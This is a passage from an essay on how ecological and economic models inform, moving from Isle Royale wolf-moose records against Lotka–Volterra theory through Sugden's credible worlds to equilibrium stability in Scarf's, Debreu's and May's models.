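Sagoff argues that the Lotka–Volterra models are like Malthus's. In 1973, Michael Gilpin fitted a related but more flexible model to the Canadian fur trade's records of lynx and hare, and the best fit made the hare the predator. Sagoff's main case is Isle Royale, an island of 210 square miles in Lake Superior, where researchers have studied wolves and moose since 1958. Moose are the wolves' main prey, so the island is about as close to the equations' two-species system as field conditions get. The Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project's *An Overview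 of the Study* covers the history up to 2011, and Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) gives the latest count.

| Years | Change in numbers | Main causes that the researchers name |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1982 | Wolves fell from 50 to 14 | Canine parvovirus, a disease that people brought in by accident |
| 1980s–1996 | Moose nearly tripled, to almost 2,400 | Few wolves |
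| 1996–1997 | Moose fell to 500 | A very severe winter, ticks and lack of food |
| 1997–2006 | Wolves rose to 30 | In part, a male from Canada who reduced inbreeding |
| About 2000–2007 | Moose fell to 385, the lowest count on record | Hot summers, ticks and wolves |
| 2006 to about 2016 | Wolves fell to 2 | Scarce moose, then inbreeding |
| 2011–2019 | Moose rose to 2,000 | Very little predation |
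| 2019–2026 | Wolves rose to 37 and moose fell to 524 | The arrival of 19 wolves from elsewhere, which the National Park Service released in 2018 and 2019 |

The Lotka–Volterra equations leave out viruses, ticks, hard winters and immigrants. Sagoff also reports that late in 2011, shortly before the mating season, the leading male of one pack drowned in a flooded mine shaft with two other wolves. By 2013 the wolves had declined from 16 to eight. No predator–prey model would have led anyone to consider such an accident. Sagoff compares these models to the stone in the folk tale of stone soup. Hungry strangers boil a stone and persuade the villagers to improve the soup with carrots, potatoes and mutton, but the stone adds nothing to the meal.

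The researchers on the island partly agree with him. After wolf and moose numbers hardly changed for a few years, ecologists concluded that the two species were in some kind of balance, but by 1969 the moose population had doubled. The Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project now describes the most important events as essentially unpredictable and says its forecasts are about as accurate as those for financial markets.

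### What the wolves do to the moose

Sagoff claims that outside events overwhelm the effect of predation so thoroughly that nobody can tell how much it matters. The Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project's analysis of its own data in *The Population Biology of Isle Royale Wolves and Moose* counts against this. In a typical year wolves kill about one moose in ten. When that share rises by one percentage point, the growth rate of the moose population falls by about one point, so the wolves are not just killing animals that were about to die anyway. Differences in the share killed account for 55 per cent of the year-to-year variation in the population's growth rate, and that share depends more on the number of wolves than on how hard the winter is.

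The other half of the model does worse. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, predators multiply faster when they have more to eat. On Isle Royale, food per wolf accounts for only 19 per cent of the variation in the wolf population's growth. The project lists disease, inbreeding and chance among the likely reasons for the rest.

Sagoff quotes a 2011 article in which the project's leaders called wolves the least important influence on short-term changes in moose numbers. The project has therefore published evidence on both sides, but he cites only one. He also holds ecology to a stricter standard than economics. He expects the law of supply to predict only the direction of change, but he expects the Lotka–Volterra models to predict the course of two populations over half a century. The ecological counterpart of the law of supply would be that moose numbers grow more slowly when there are more wolves,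 other things being equal, and this is a fairly good generalisation on Isle Royale.

Since Sagoff wrote, the Park Service has in effect run the experiment. While wolves were nearly absent, moose increased by 22 per cent a year for four years, according to Michigan Public's *Wolf population on Isle Royale drops to 3* (2015). After the Park Service released new wolves, moose numbers fell by about three quarters. Both changes are in the direction the prey equation implies.

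Adding up the causes still gives the wrong number. Michigan Tech estimates that wolves killed about 24 per cent of the moose in the year before the 2026 count, close to the highest rate on record. Subtracting predation from the 22 per cent growth rate would give a decline of two per cent a year at worst, but between 2019 and 2026 the herd shrank by an average of about 17 per cent a year. A shortage of food explains part of the gap. Balsam fir makes up half of the moose's winter diet, and they had browsed the island's young firs so heavily that the trees have yet to recover. In the year that Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Winter Study* (2023) describes, starvation killed more moose than wolves did. Calves explain another part, because the project's predation rate leaves out those younger than about seven months, and observers saw none during the 2026 winter count. The 22 per cent was the growth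 rate moose could reach with enough food and hardly any wolves, and it did not stay fixed while wolves were killing them.

Here the model's assumptions help somewhat in identifying what interfered. The model assumes that prey never run short of food, and food is one of the things that ran short, so an ecologist who had listed the assumptions would have thought of it. The list would have been less useful in 1980, because assuming a constant death rate for wolves excludes every disease and accident equally and doesn't suggest which to look for.

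### Informing without forces

The philosopher Justin Donhauser has defended theoretical ecology against Sagoff in several papers. *Differentiating and defusing theoretical Ecology's criticisms* (2017) answers Sagoff's objections one at a time. By then, Sagoff had conceded that ecologists long ago stopped believing that nature has purposes. Donhauser's fullest reply on models, *Informative ecological models without ecological forces* (2020), disputes the view behind Sagoff's test. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Sagoff misunderstands how ecologists use these models, and the methods he attacks have already proved informative. If Donhauser is right, an ecologist can learn from the Lotka–Volterra equations without supposing that a general force of predation causes the deaths of individual moose.

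The work on Isle Royale is a good example of such use. The researchers used predator–prey theory to decide what to measure, such as kills per wolf and the share of moose killed. They found that kills per wolf depend on the ratio of moose to wolves, whereas in the simplest equations they depend only on the number of moose. The theory therefore helped the researchers discover where it was wrong. This would not satisfy a park manager who wants to know how many moose there will be in five years, and Sagoff's test is fair for a model offered for that purpose.

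Tao (2025), in *Ecology as a Science of Functional Roles*, argues that ecologists' generalisations are about roles, such as predator and prey, that many species fill in many places, rather than laws about whole ecosystems or histories of single sites. On that view, the effect of predators on the growth of their prey is the kind of finding that ecologists can generalise from Isle Royale to other places, but they have to check the other causes again in each one. In northern Minnesota, for example, people caused 80 per cent of the wolf deaths that researchers could identify, according to a 1989 study that Sagoff cites. A predator equation in which wolves decline mainly because they lack prey would therefore be a poor guide there.

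Sarah Hoy, an ecologist who co-leads the Isle Royale project, expects the wolves to decline soon because food is running low, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wolves Are Thriving at Michigan's Isle Royale National Park*. The Lotka–Volterra model would predict the same. A similar forecast in 1998, after the moose population had collapsed, would have been wrong. The wolves did well for the next six years, partly because of the male who had crossed the ice from Canada in 1997. The researchers did not find out about him until 14 years later.

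## Reasoning by similarity from an invented world

Friedman's defence of economic man relies on a record of successful predictions, and Mill's relies on causes that people already know to be real. Some of the most admired models in economics have little of either. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) discusses two of them, George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market and Thomas Schelling's 1978 model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Neither Akerlof nor Schelling proposed a testable hypothesis, but Sugden, who builds such models himself, is convinced that economists have learned something true about the real world from both models.

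Sugden thinks that Akerlof and Schelling each invented a world, and that it is a mistake to look for the real market or city they were simplifying. The modeller deduces what happens in the invented world, but can draw conclusions about the real world only by induction, by which Sugden means any step from particular cases to a more general claim. He thinks we can be more confident in this step the easier it is to believe that the invented world could have been real.

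### Schelling's checkerboard

Schelling asked his readers to rule a sheet of paper into 64 squares and scatter dimes and pennies over it, leaving some squares empty. The coins stand for two groups of people, such as the black and white residents of an American city. A coin has up to eight neighbours, which are the coins on the squares around it. In one version, a coin is content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Discontented coins move to the nearest empty square where they would be content, until no discontented coins are left. Schelling reported a very strong tendency towards sharply segregated patterns, and Sugden found the same when he tried it on a computer.

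The preference is mild, since it is met if at least a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind. It is compatible even with complete mixing, where dimes and pennies alternate across the whole board. A coin in the middle has four neighbours of its own kind out of eight, a coin on the edge has two out of five, and a coin in the corner has one out of three. The preference is met in every case, so no coin moves.

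A random scatter does not settle into that pattern. A dime with three dimes among its eight neighbours has just enough to stay. If one of the three moves away, the dime is left with two out of seven, so it moves too, which may leave another dime short. Each dime that moves settles where dimes are more common than in the place it left, making its new neighbourhood less attractive to pennies. The coins end up far more segregated than any of them required.

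Sugden claims that segregation evolves however mild the preference is, provided that people are not completely indifferent. That seems too strong. Suppose a coin moves only when more than 90 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours would then move only if all eight were of the other kind, which is true of about one such coin in 256 on a random board with equal numbers of dimes and pennies. Hardly any coins would move, and the board would stay almost as mixed as it started.

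### From the checkerboard to a real city

Applied to Schelling's model, the induction that Sugden describes has three premises and a conclusion:

- In the checkerboard city, a mild preference against being heavily outnumbered causes sharp segregation.
- People in real cities have this preference.
- Real cities are sharply segregated.
- Therefore, there is reason to believe that this preference causes the segregation of real cities.

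Sugden also describes two shorter versions. To make a prediction, a modeller leaves out the premise that real cities are segregated and concludes that they will be. To find a cause, a modeller leaves out the premise about real people's preferences and infers those preferences from the segregation. Philosophers call this second version abduction, which means reasoning from an effect to a cause that would explain it.

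To avoid induction, one could turn all of Schelling's assumptions into conditions and claim only that if people lived on a grid, came in exactly two colours and so on, their cities would be segregated. Sugden points out that this is a theorem and not a claim about any city. He also doubts that the grid isolates anything, and asks what one would have to seal off to make Norwich, where he works, resemble a checkerboard. He compares such models to fruit flies, which biologists use to test ideas about evolution in other species even though the flies are not simplified versions of those species.

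To show that the step is ordinary, Sugden gives the example of a person who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Detroit and Pittsburgh and therefore expects it in Cleveland. The person assumes that similar forces are at work in all these cities, whatever those forces may be. Real cities then serve as models of one another, and Sugden asks why an imaginary city should not do the same.

One answer is that an observer can reason from Baltimore to Cleveland without knowing what causes segregation, because a cause common to large American industrial cities is probably present in both. Schelling's checkerboard contains only the cause he put there. If segregation came mainly from lenders who refused mortgages to black buyers, Baltimore would still be a good guide to Cleveland, but the checkerboard would not.

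### Animals that respect ownership

In 2009 Sugden extended his account to biology, using the example of John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker, who in 1976 used game theory to study contests between animals. They had not borrowed the method from economists, most of whom then used game theory only for perfectly rational players. In the biological version, natural selection takes the place of reasoning. Economists later adopted this version.

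The simplest model of this kind is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals want the same territory, which is worth ten points of reproductive success. Each can fight or merely display. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining ten points or losing twenty to injury, so each averages minus five. If only one fights, it takes the territory and the other retreats with nothing. If neither fights, each has an even chance of getting the territory, so each averages five.

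Suppose now that one animal always arrives first, and that every animal is as often the owner as the intruder. In a population where owners fight and intruders retreat, an animal gains ten as an owner and nothing as an intruder, an average of five. A mutant that always fights gains ten as an owner but loses five as an intruder, an average of 2.5. A mutant that never fights gains five as an owner and nothing as an intruder, also an average of 2.5. Selection therefore eliminates both mutants, and the animals settle their contests without injury, even though none of them holds back for the good of the species.

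The induction has the same form as Schelling's. In the model, selection for individual advantage produces restraint. Selection also operates on real animals, many of which show restraint, so there is some reason to think that selection for individual advantage is the cause. The example also shows a limit of such reasoning. This simple game can explain why a contest ends without a fight, but not why the owner usually wins, because the arithmetic is the same when intruders fight and owners retreat, a pattern that biologists call paradoxical. By 1982 Maynard Smith knew of only a few apparent cases in nature, and he took their rarity to support the view that such patterns are possible but unlikely.

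### What makes a world credible

Sugden compares a credible model to a realistic novel. Readers do not expect the events to have happened, but they object if someone in the novel acts out of character. In the same way, the assumptions of a model should fit together. If an economist makes people perfectly rational in one part of a model and has them follow rough rules of thumb in another, the economist has probably chosen the assumptions to get a particular result. The assumptions should also fit what we know about causes in the real world, but they need not match any particular place. Similarly, a novelist whose hero is a middle-aged Englishman may call him Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich, since he has to have some name, age and home.

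Akerlof's model shows both the appeal of this comparison and a weakness in it. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only cars worth up to $1,000 to them, so the average car on sale is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, and nobody will pay $1,000. The same is true at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

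Sugden treats the assumption that buyers value cars at 50 per cent more than sellers do as a harmless detail, like Frank's age. But if buyers valued cars at two and a half times what sellers do, the average car on sale at $1,000 would be worth $1,250 to them, and they would buy it. We can imagine a market with either figure, so we cannot learn which details the result depends on by judging whether a world is credible.

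Credibility may not even be a reliable sign of what is possible. In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sjölin Wirling (2021) points out that a well-constructed story can describe something impossible. An early science-fiction story about a disturbance in the ether, the substance physicists once thought carried light, would have seemed credible to readers who did not know that physicists had abandoned it. She concludes that credibility is evidence of possibility only when the person judging has the right background knowledge. Knowing the laws of nature is not enough, because they allow far more than economists and biologists want to consider. She thinks defenders of credible worlds have yet to say what else the judge must know.

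### Economic man and equilibrium as invented worlds

Sugden (2012), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, accepts that judgements of this kind are partly subjective. He imagines two economists looking at a model in which rational choice produces a pattern that also occurs in the real world. One believes most people decide much as economic man does, and the other believes they often rely on the mental shortcuts psychologists study. The first will find the model more like the world and be more impressed by it. Economic man may therefore seem credible to economists partly because they have spent years working with the concept.

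The judgement need not be the same for every use of economic man. A buyer in Akerlof's market has to ask why anyone would sell a good car so cheaply, as most buyers of used cars have done. Boat owners in the fishery model have to compare what they would earn at sea and ashore. Both worlds are easier to believe in than one where people correctly plan their spending for the next 40 years. The people represented by coins in Schelling's model do no calculation beyond counting their neighbours, so evidence that people are poor calculators hardly affects his model.

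A population at equilibrium has seemed credible for much longer. Herodotus's story about the gods and the slow-breeding predators was coherent and agreed with what his readers believed about causes, and Sugden's two criteria require little more than that. On Isle Royale, a few years of steady counts convinced ecologists of a balance that did not last. In both cases people judged the idea by what they already believed or had recently seen.

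Sugden answers the worry that this makes science a matter of taste. He says a community of researchers earns its authority by discovering regularities that are unexpected but predictable. This standard is reasonable, but it means economists and ecologists must have a record of successful predictions before others have reason to trust their sense of what is credible. Sugden's account therefore still relies on prediction, though on the record of a whole field rather than of each model.

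### Is the step an induction?

In *Sugden on Economic Models*, Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2018) argues that Sugden misdescribes the inference from models to the real world. We may generalise from some members of a natural kind to others, as from some samples of copper to all copper. But model cities and real cities do not form a natural kind, because no causes operate in a model city, which at best represents the causes that operate in a real one.

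On his view, the inference is an abduction. A real city is segregated, and cities where people have mild preferences become segregated, so perhaps people in this city have mild preferences. But cities where people have strong prejudices also become segregated, so the same reasoning supports equally well the conclusion that people in this city have strong prejudices. The modeller has only a possible explanation. To show that it is the actual one, someone has to rule out the others, for instance by showing that the conditions they require are absent. The model's credibility by itself therefore matters less than how it compares with rival explanations.

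Sugden had already included abduction among his versions of the argument, so part of the disagreement is over the word "induction". The point about rival explanations is more serious. Sugden's 2012 article partly answers it by arguing that a simple model that reproduces a real pattern within economists' usual constraints is hard to build, so success is surprising and gives some reason to believe the model. This argument works best when few other models would reproduce the same pattern. Segregation alone is a poor test, because strong prejudice and deliberate policy would produce it too. Sugden adds that the boundaries between groups move over time both on the checkerboard and in real cities. A match in such details could help to exclude rivals, though on Schelling's board the boundaries stop moving once every coin has enough neighbours of its own kind.

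Nancy Cartwright objected, also in 2009, that we should not extend a conclusion to situations that differ in ways we know to matter. Economists have few general principles to work from, so their results often depend on the extra assumptions she had warned about. She thinks that applying a result to the real world requires independent evidence that the cause has a capacity, because we can use a model to measure what a cause contributes but not to show that the contribution is stable.

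Part of her case concerns the checkerboard. If people always prefer more mixing to less, and do not mind whether they are in the majority, the degree of segregation depends on the shape of the space they live in. Sugden replied that this assumes completely different preferences, so it does not count against Schelling's result. He seems to be right, but his reply does not answer her general objection. The value that Akerlof's buyers put on cars, for example, is a detail that matters.

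Cartwright and Sugden also want different things from a model. Sugden looks for the cause of a pattern that has already occurred, while Cartwright wants to know what will happen if someone changes the cause. A historian of the Prince Edward Island lobster fishery could use Gordon's model in Sugden's way, to suggest why there were so many boats. An official who proposes to limit the fleet needs to know what the limit would do, and the model's likeness to the island is not enough to show that.

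### Models as analogies and as criticism

In *Economic Models as Analogies* (2013), the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler agree with much of Sugden's account but drop the general claim. They distinguish between reasoning from rules and reasoning from cases, as a doctor does when she remembers a similar patient. They suggest that economists often treat a model as one more case, a theoretical one, and leave others to judge which real problems resemble it.

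Their main example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the model, both players care only about money, so the first offers almost nothing and the second accepts. In experiments, people often behave differently. These results refute the model if it is meant as a general rule about how people play, but not if it is meant as one case to compare with others. An economist who has to predict what two firms will do with millions of dollars at stake can ask whether the firms are more like the players in the model or the people in the laboratory.

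This account describes how many economists talk, and explains why false assumptions bother them so little. It also makes a model very hard to criticise. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test such reasoning until someone specifies how to measure similarity, which economists rarely do. They also give theoretical and experimental cases the same standing, which is harder to accept. An experiment can reveal something about people that the experimenter did not expect, whereas the players in the model accept tiny offers because the modeller assumed they care only about money.

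A model can also be useful for exposing a bad argument, even if it doesn't closely resemble anything. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018, *Economics*) give the example of a government that estimates the revenue from a new tax by multiplying the tax by current sales. An economist can point out that people will probably buy less, even if nobody can say how much less. They say that a theory predicts an outcome if it follows from every plausible model of the situation, and criticises an argument if the argument works in only some of these models, or in none.

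Suppose a minister reasons that since the fishery's 20 boats land 100 tonnes a year, 32 boats will land 160. In the long run, 32 boats land 64 tonnes in Schaefer's version of the model and about 123 in Gordon's. If both versions are plausible, an economist cannot predict whether the catch will rise or fall, but can tell the minister that neither version supports the figure of 160.

Schelling presented his checkerboard model partly as something that might discredit claims that supposedly "stand to reason". One such claim is that segregation must come from deliberate policy or strong prejudice. To discredit it, the checkerboard only needs to be possible. In 2000 Sugden thought that Schelling must also have meant to explain real segregation, because Schelling wrote so much about real people. By 2009 Sugden regretted having called Schelling's and Akerlof's methods clearly realist, but he still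 held that such models can support conclusions about the world.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, place Sugden's credible worlds close to a third use, in which economists test whether their standard assumptions are consistent with a puzzling fact. They think evolutionary biology is the nearest parallel, since biologists also ask whether odd behaviour is consistent with selection. The Hawk–Dove game fits this use well. They also warn that an economist may offer a model as a description of the world and, when the audience objects, say that it was only an exercise.

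### Reiss's paradox

In 2012 the philosopher Julian Reiss argued that there is something wrong with the whole idea of explaining the world by false models. Mäki, in *On a paradox of truth*, quotes the three claims that make up what Reiss called the explanation paradox:

- Economic models are false.
- Economic models are nevertheless explanatory.
- Only true accounts can explain.

Each is plausible, but they cannot all be true. Reiss's example was a model that Harold Hotelling published in 1929. Two shops stand on a street with customers spread evenly along it, and everyone buys from the nearer shop. Each shop can win customers by moving towards the other, so they end up side by side in the middle. Hotelling thought this might explain why competing brands of cider taste alike and why America's two main parties resemble each other. No real market is a line without width, but many economists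 feel they understand something better after seeing the model.

Sugden rejects the claim that only true accounts can explain. He thinks explaining something may require only finding a similarity between a model and the world, and he describes explanation as "ultimately a psychological notion". On this view, an explanation of segregation could satisfy everyone and still be wrong about the cause. Hoyningen-Huene avoids this problem by denying that models explain particular cases. He thinks they only suggest explanations, which researchers then have to fill in and test.

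Mäki denies that economic models have to be false. He argues that we should judge a model's truth only by the parts that the modeller uses to represent something. The economist Bill Phillips built a machine in which water flowing between plastic tanks stood for money flowing through the economy. The water's wetness does not make his model false, because Phillips did not use it to represent any property of money. Similarly, Hotelling's line leaves out every difference between ciders except one, such as sourness, but may still be a true account of how competition works along that dimension.

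This removes the contradiction, because a model that contains false assumptions can still be true of what it is about. It doesn't show that any particular model is true, which Mäki treats as a separate question. Gordon's and Schaefer's versions of the fishery model differ on whether free entry reduces the catch, so at least one of them is wrong on this point in any given port. To find out which, one would need records of the port's boats and landings.

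## Checking that the model reaches its own equilibrium

Before using a port's records to check whether free entry ends with 32 boats and 200 tonnes of fish, we can check whether it does so in the model. The fishery equations have an equilibrium at those values, but a fleet and a stock that start elsewhere may not reach it. If they don't, the model gives no reason to expect that outcome in a real port, even if all its assumptions are true.

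To check whether the model reaches its equilibrium, we need rules for how the fish stock and the fleet change when they are away from it. Schaefer's equation gives the rule for the fish. For the boats, we can assume that the fleet grows by ten per cent a year for every $1,000 of profit per boat, and shrinks at the same rate for losses. With N tonnes of fish and E boats, the fleet changes at the rate 0.001NE − 0.2E, which has the same form and numbers as the predator equation in the worked case. The fish are prey with a carrying capacity, so the open-access equilibrium is stable. After a small disturbance, the fleet and the stock swing around it about once every 25 years, and the swings halve in size in about 17 years. The model therefore returns to its equilibrium, but a port could spend decades away from it.

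The historian Nicola Giocoli found that during the twentieth century economists turned from explaining how a market reaches equilibrium to proving that an equilibrium exists (cited in Denis, 2006, *The hypostatisation of the concept of equilibrium in neoclassical economics*).

### Prices that never settle

In the standard model of a whole economy, people own goods, sell them at the going prices and buy the best bundle they can afford. The excess demand for a good is the amount people want minus the amount there is. Prices are at equilibrium when excess demand is zero for every good. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, reviews proofs that such prices exist under quite general conditions. To find out whether prices reach equilibrium, economists usually assume that a price rises when excess demand is positive and falls when it is negative.

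*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) describes an economy in which prices don't reach equilibrium. It has three people and three goods, say bread, cheese and wine. Each person owns one unit of one good and wants equal amounts of that good and one other. The first owns bread and wants bread and cheese, the second owns cheese and wants cheese and wine, and the third owns wine and wants wine and bread. If all prices are equal, each person sells half a unit of their own good and buys half a unit of the other good they want, so every market clears. No other relative prices clear all three markets.

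Now suppose bread costs $2 and cheese and wine cost $1 each. The bread owner has $2 to spend and takes two-thirds of a unit each of bread and cheese. The cheese owner takes half a unit each of cheese and wine, and the wine owner takes a third of a unit each of wine and bread. The demand for bread is exactly one unit, so its price doesn't change at first, even though it is twice the others. The demand for cheese is 7/6 and the demand for wine is 5/6, so the price of cheese rises and the price of wine falls. Cheese later becomes the most expensive good, then wine, and then bread again.

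Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the prices of bread, cheese and wine, the price of bread changes at the rate

dp₁/dt = p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

and the other two equations follow by rotating the subscripts. Scarf showed that the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. In this case they are 6 and 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 are about $1.41 each, and their product is 2.83. Since the product stays at 2, the prices never become equal. Like the quantity H in the predator–prey model, it keeps the system on a closed loop.

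The fixed proportions make this an extreme case, but Scarf also constructed milder ones in which prices that start near equilibrium move away from it. He thought instability was probably fairly common. Economists already knew of some stable cases, such as markets with only two goods, or markets where a rise in the price of any good increases demand for all the others.

Scarf offered three interpretations of his result. Real prices might cycle, the rule for changing prices might be wrong, or real people's tastes and holdings might be more alike than in his examples. The second interpretation has some support. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium can be stable under one adjustment rule and unstable under another. Also, nobody in the model changes prices as the rule describes, because everyone takes prices as given.

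Even so, the rule predicted how prices moved when real people traded. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), experimenters set up laboratory markets modeled on Scarf's example, in which people traded by making offers to buy and sell. Average prices circled in the predicted direction when the model implied cycles, and converged when it implied convergence. This shows that Scarf's cycles can occur among real traders, but not that tastes and holdings like those in his example are common outside the laboratory.

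### What rational individuals imply about a market

Three economists showed between 1972 and 1974 that the usual definition of rationality excludes almost no such examples. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that over some range of relative prices, any polynomial can be the excess demand for a good in a market where everyone maximises utility. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu strengthened the result, now known as the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem.

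Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, sets out Debreu's version. Market excess demand inherits three properties from rational individuals:

- It changes continuously with prices.
- Its total value is zero, because people spend exactly what they earn.
- It depends only on relative prices.

Debreu proved that any function with these properties is the excess demand of some group of rational consumers, as long as no price is too close to zero.

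Take a market with two goods, and let p be the price of fish in loaves of bread. Suppose the excess demand for fish is

−(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3)

Excess demand for fish is zero at prices of one, two and three loaves, so there are three equilibria. At a price slightly above two, excess demand is positive and the price rises to three, while slightly below two it is negative and the price falls to one. By Debreu's theorem, some group of perfectly rational consumers would produce this market, so knowing only that consumers are rational isn't enough to predict the price of fish.

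Rationality restricts so little because a price change also redistributes income. When the price of bread rises in Scarf's market, its owner becomes richer and buys more cheese. The definition of economic man restricts how a person spends a given income, but not who owns what. Making people more alike may not help either. Mantel showed in 1976 that the result holds even if the share of income each person spends on each good depends only on prices, not on how rich they are. In 1986, Kirman and a co-author extended it to people with identical tastes but different holdings.

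Debreu considered it "excessively strong" to require a single equilibrium, and showed that equilibria are almost always isolated, so after a small change the economy might move to the nearest new one. But we can expect this only if that equilibrium is stable. *Still Dead After All These Years* (1999) points out that a market may never reach an unstable equilibrium, or may leave it after a small shock.

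The theorem shows that badly behaved markets are possible, but not that they are likely. Kirman himself suggests that differences between people may help make market demand more regular. An economist may therefore still be able to show that a particular market has one stable equilibrium, but only with facts about people's tastes and holdings.

### One agent for the whole economy

A market with a single rational consumer has one stable equilibrium. Macroeconomists have therefore often replaced all consumers with a "representative agent", whose choices are supposed to match the sum of everyone's choices. Kirman objects that they are assuming the uniqueness and stability they could not derive. He seems right, because a model built this way passes the check whatever the real consumers are like.

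A single representative agent can exactly replace many consumers only in special cases. Suppose a fisherman would spend an extra $100 on rent and a banker would spend it on wine. Moving $100 from the fisherman to the banker raises the demand for wine, although total income stays the same. A model in which the representative agent's demand depends only on total income would leave out this change. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that for total demand to depend only on total income, everyone must divide an extra dollar in the same way.

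Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, showed that a group's combined preferences usually don't even belong to the same family as its members' preferences. For example, economists often assume that a person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike risking a given share of their wealth, is the same at every level of wealth. If two people with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 share a common reward, and their utilities get equal weight, the pair's coefficient falls from 0.5 when the reward is 1 to about 0.24 when it is 100, so the pair doesn't have constant relative risk aversion. Jackson and Yariv also proved that when people consume separately, a representative agent exists only if utility rises in a straight line with consumption, which excludes most of the functions that macroeconomists use.

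The representative-agent shortcut can also lead to the wrong advice. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative agent prefers one of two situations and every person it represents prefers the other. A policy that affects people differently may also change their combined behaviour, so that the original representative agent no longer matches it. Someone could still argue that the differences between people are negligible for a particular question, but checking this would require a model in which people differ.

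### Large communities of stable species

Many ecologists once thought that communities with more species and more links between them were more stable. In 1972 Robert May, who had trained as a physicist, tested this idea on communities whose links he drew at random. As Akjouj et al. (2024), in *Complex systems in ecology*, explain, the argument starts by assuming that the community has an equilibrium with every species present. Let xᵢ be the small distance of species i from its equilibrium number. Then

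dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The first term means that each species, if it were alone, would return to equilibrium at a rate that May set to one. Mᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. It is zero with probability 1 − C, and otherwise a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which measures the typical strength of an interaction.

Any disturbance is a mixture of basic patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. These rates are the real parts of the eigenvalues of the system, and the community is stable only if all of them are negative. Without interactions, every rate is −1. With S species, each receives about SC random pushes of typical size σ. Because positive and negative pushes partly cancel, their sum grows only with the square root of their number, so its typical size is σ√(SC). Allesina and Tang (2012) give the exact picture for large communities, in which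 the eigenvalues lie within a circle centred at −1 with radius σ√(SC). The whole circle is on the negative side if

σ√(SC) < 1

Jacquet et al. (2016) give the more general form, in which the strength of each species' self-regulation replaces the one on the right.

With 250 species and a tenth of the possible links, SC is 25, so σ must be below 0.2. With 1,000 species and the same share of links, the limit falls to 0.1. A large community can therefore be unstable even though every species in it would be stable alone.

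Real communities differ from May's random ones in several ways. Wolves gain from moose and moose lose from wolves, whereas in May's model the signs of the two effects are unrelated. Allesina and Tang extended the analysis to predator-prey pairs and found that they make stability easier to achieve. Links may also form clusters. In one set of computer experiments with 12 species and 15 per cent of the possible links, randomly linked communities were almost never stable, but 35 per cent were stable when the same number of links joined species only within three separate groups of four. Species that could not live together may also have disappeared long ago, which a random draw ignores.

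Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024) note in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* that large, complex biological systems are often stable. This suggests that real communities have some structure that May's random ones lack, not that his mathematics is wrong. His criterion is therefore more useful for refuting the claim that complexity alone brings stability than for predicting whether a particular forest is stable.

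### One equation, three kinds of behaviour

Even a single species can fail to settle. The logistic equation in its original form always leads to K, because growth responds to crowding at once. Many insects breed once a year, so their numbers change in steps:

N′ = N + rN(1 − N/K)

Here N′ is next year's population. With K = 1,000 and 500 animals at the start, the equation gives these numbers:

| r | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Long run |
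|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 875 | 1,039 | 978 | 1,010 | 995 | 1,003 | Settles at 1,000 |
| 2.2 | 1,050 | 935 | 1,069 | 906 | 1,093 | 869 | Alternates between 746 and 1,163 |
| 2.8 | 1,200 | 528 | 1,226 | 451 | 1,144 | 683 | Never settles or repeats |

In all three cases 1,000 is an equilibrium. Near it, each year multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1 − r. If r is 1.5, the factor is −0.5, so the population overshoots but gets closer each time. If r is 2.2, the factor is −1.2, and the overshoots grow until the population settles into a two-year cycle.

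May (1975), in *Biological Populations Obeying Difference Equations*, found that the equilibrium is stable for r below 2. Above that, the population settles into a two-year cycle, which is stable up to about 2.45. Cycles of four years, eight years and so on follow, and chaos begins at about 2.57. A chaotic population fluctuates irregularly even though the model is fully deterministic, and tiny differences in starting size grow. With r = 2.8, a population that starts at 500 has 253 animals after 16 years, while one that starts at 501 has 423.

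At r = 2.8, the equation predicts a negative population the year after any population above about 1,357, which is biologically impossible. But May found the same sequence of behaviour in a version without this flaw. There, the long-run average stays close to K even in chaos, so a correct average would again be no evidence that the population has settled. Another version with yearly steps always settles, so breeding once a year is not enough to produce chaos. Field data are needed to determine how often real populations are chaotic.

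### Many equilibria, or impossible ones

May's criterion applies to an equilibrium he assumed to exist. Recent work instead uses Lotka–Volterra equations for many species to determine which equilibria exist. Louis-Sarrola and Ros (2026), in *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model*, draw the interactions at random and let species die out. If the interactions vary little, the community always reaches the same stable equilibrium. As the interactions vary more, fewer species survive. When only half the species are left, the equilibrium becomes unstable, and beyond that point the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of species.

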